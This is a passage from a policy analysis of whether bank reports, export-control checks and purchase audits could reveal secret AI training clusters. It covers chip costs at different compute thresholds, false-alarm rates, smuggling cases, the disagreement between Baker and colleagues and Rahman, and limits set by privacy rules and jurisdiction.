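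| Training run completed in one year | H100s | Chips alone | With servers and network | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, above which Scher and colleagues would ban training | 80 | $2 million | $4 million | 0.12 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold | 800 | $20 million | $40 million | 1.2 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in California and New York | 8,000 | $200 million | $400 million | 12 MW |

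Nobody could find such a purchase in a chip maker's published totals. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That figure is rounded to the nearest $100 million, so the $20 million of chips for a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run would be too small to notice. Even the chips for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be less than 0.2% of the quarter's revenue. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's past sales, which were good by the standards of the field, differed from the company's own counts by hundreds of thousands of chips.

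A single $40 million payment for AI servers would stand out in records of individual transactions. Reg Report's *Chinese money launderers in U.S., used by Mexico-based drug cartels* (2025) describes FinCEN's analysis of 137,153 bank reports from 2020 to 2024 that it associated with Chinese money-laundering networks. The reports covered $312 billion of suspicious transactions, an average of about $2.3 million per report, and a report can cover several transactions. The server payment would be nearly 18 times that average.

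Purchase records would be especially useful for finding the 800-chip cluster because it would draw only about 1.2 megawatts, well below the level at which satellites readily detect data centres. The 8,000-chip cluster would be roughly at that level. A developer could instead rent the 800 chips for about $19 million a year at October 2026 prices, in which case identity checks by cloud companies would be the more relevant safeguard.

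The cost of a given amount of compute also falls as chips improve. At the 2025 price of $57,000 each with networking, about 320 GB200s could do the work of the 800 H100s for $18 million. More efficient training methods lower the cost too. The timetable in Scher and colleagues' proposal implies that an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which is plausible for efficient 8-bit training and 2.5 times the speed assumed in the table. At that speed, 320 H100s costing $16 million would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year. A law requiring banks to report chip purchases above a fixed dollar amount would therefore gradually stop covering training runs it was meant to catch.

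### False alarms

FinCEN and BIS caution that no single warning sign necessarily indicates a crime, and several of their signs fit ordinary AI companies. A start-up may have hardly any website, and a buyer may pay well above last year's price because chips are scarce. The SPV that bought Google's chips for Anthropic would probably have looked suspicious to a bank that knew nothing about the deal, because it was a new company spending about $35 billion on chips for someone else to use.

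The number of false alarms depends heavily on the size of purchase that authorities want to catch. Data centre sales made up about 93% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, or roughly $108 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of this came from orders of one size and that a bank's screening wrongly flagged 5% of those orders.

| Price of the chips | H100s | Orders in a quarter | False alarms |
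|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 8,000 | 54 | 3 |
| $20 million | 800 | 540 | 27 |
| $2 million | 80 | 5,400 | 270 |
| $400,000 | 16 | 27,000 | 1,350 |

Investigators could follow up 27 alarms a quarter without much difficulty, but more than a thousand would be much harder. Resale would increase the number of alarms because each distributor in the chain makes its own payment. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS already struggles to carry out its checks because of its small budget and outdated technology. They doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would be enough to solve this.

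FinCEN handles large numbers of reports on other subjects. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a FinCEN analysis of 33,904 reports on suspected cryptocurrency scams over a little more than two years, or about 1,200 a month. But FinCEN was looking for patterns across all the reports, while resolving an alarm about chips requires someone to find out where the chips are.

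A system of declarations would make undeclared capacity much easier to find. If a buyer had already declared a cluster that matched the size of its purchase, an investigator could close the case in minutes and concentrate on buyers who had declared nothing. Export controls alone don't provide a list of declared clusters, so financial intelligence should work better under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose than it does today.

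### Smuggling cases

In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme also involved deceiving on-site inspectors. The case suggests a limit to the warning signs, because a bank would normally have little reason to question a payment to a well-known American manufacturer. It isn't evidence that payment records catch smugglers, because Avellar and Grunewald don't say what first exposed the scheme.

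Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check a random sample of exported chips by comparing the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-user statement with each other, and then with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's records. They rate these checks as low in effectiveness when used alone, partly because a company can forge documents. Resale is another obstacle, because the few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, sell to many small resellers around the world, and following every chip through them would not be feasible. The checks are better suited to confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to prohibited customers.

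The scale of past smuggling is also discouraging, because the existing reporting system didn't prevent it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That many chips could fill between 125 and 1,250 clusters of 800 and, at $25,000 each, would have cost between $2.5 billion and $25 billion. Much of that money presumably went through banks. Some of it may have moved before the 2023 notice, or through banks that have no duty to report to FinCEN, and investigators may have received reports that they couldn't act on in time.

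### The dispute over financial audits

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives financial records only a minor role. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including security features in chips, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence work, and believe that each could eventually verify compliance by itself. They consider financial audits one of 15 supplementary mechanisms, each of which is either too limited in scope or could clearly be circumvented even when done well. An auditor could check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, but the organisation could forge the documents. They add that forgery would be harder alongside a whistleblower programme, presumably because more people would have to keep the secret.

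Rahman is more optimistic and considers financial and procurement intelligence very well suited to finding secret training projects. The hardware costs millions to billions of dollars, and Rahman thinks purchases on this scale are easy to detect when private organisations in market economies make them. Governments are harder to catch, and Rahman accepts that no single conventional intelligence tool would be enough to catch a determined one.

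Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Baker and colleagues discuss audits of documents that the suspected organisation supplies. Rahman includes evidence that investigators gather themselves, and places it within national intelligence work, which Baker and colleagues count as one of their six full layers. An organisation can forge its own invoices fairly easily, but the forgery will fail if investigators also have honest records from the seller and the bank.

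The two papers also concern different opponents. Baker and colleagues want methods that work against governments determined to hide a violation. Such a government may control the bank, the seller and the auditor, so their records could all agree and still be false. A private company usually controls none of them. The low ranking therefore seems right for a secret government project, but too low for a company that buys its chips from sellers in cooperating countries.

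Even for private buyers, though, "easily detectable" seems too strong, given the billions of dollars of chips that smugglers may have moved. A large payment is easy to detect only if someone is looking for it and has the legal power to ask what it was for. A buyer can also disguise who is paying or what the money is for, so finding nothing suspicious in the records doesn't prove there is no hidden cluster.

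Financial records can also help test what a known organisation says about its computing. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that claims to use $1 billion of compute for weather simulations. The bill might be genuine, but the explanation would be suspicious because weather simulation doesn't fit the company's business.

### Privacy, bank secrecy and jurisdiction

Most of the people and companies whose purchases banks reported would have done nothing wrong, and they wouldn't know about the reports, because the Bank Secrecy Act forbids banks to disclose that they have filed one. In September 2026 FinCEN and the American banking regulators clarified that this secrecy doesn't cover the underlying facts. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money as long as it doesn't reveal a report. A bank could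 therefore resolve many false alarms about chip purchases by briefly questioning the customer.

The same distinction might help international inspectors, because an agreement could give them access to some of the underlying invoices and payment records while American authorities kept banks' suspicions secret. Those documents are sensitive too, since they would show competitors and rival governments who was buying chips and how many. Spot checks would expose much less of this information than handing over complete sales records.

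Recent changes in American rules have mostly favoured privacy and lower costs over visibility. In March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their owners, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. An investigator who sees a new American company buying servers therefore can't rely on FinCEN's register to find out who owns it. FinCEN has also withdrawn a proposal to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. This should matter much less for AI chips, because payments for a large cluster would normally be far above any such threshold.

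In June 2026, FinCEN encouraged banks to share more information with each other under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, including information about sanctions evasion, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026). This could help when a chip buyer has accounts at several banks and each sees only part of the spending.

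Jurisdiction is probably the hardest of these problems. American export law applies to foreign resellers of American chips, and BIS can fine them, but it can't readily inspect their records without help from their governments. This matters because much of the concern is now about indirect routes. Gonzalez (2026), in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*, reports that BIS announced controls in November aimed at this kind of diversion. If a reseller and its customer are both abroad and use foreign banks, the payment may never reach a bank that reports to FinCEN.

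American authorities would see even less of a sale by Huawei to a Chinese buyer, because the seller, the buyer and probably the bank would all be in China. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require China to let inspectors check Huawei's sales records and the United States to let them check Nvidia's.
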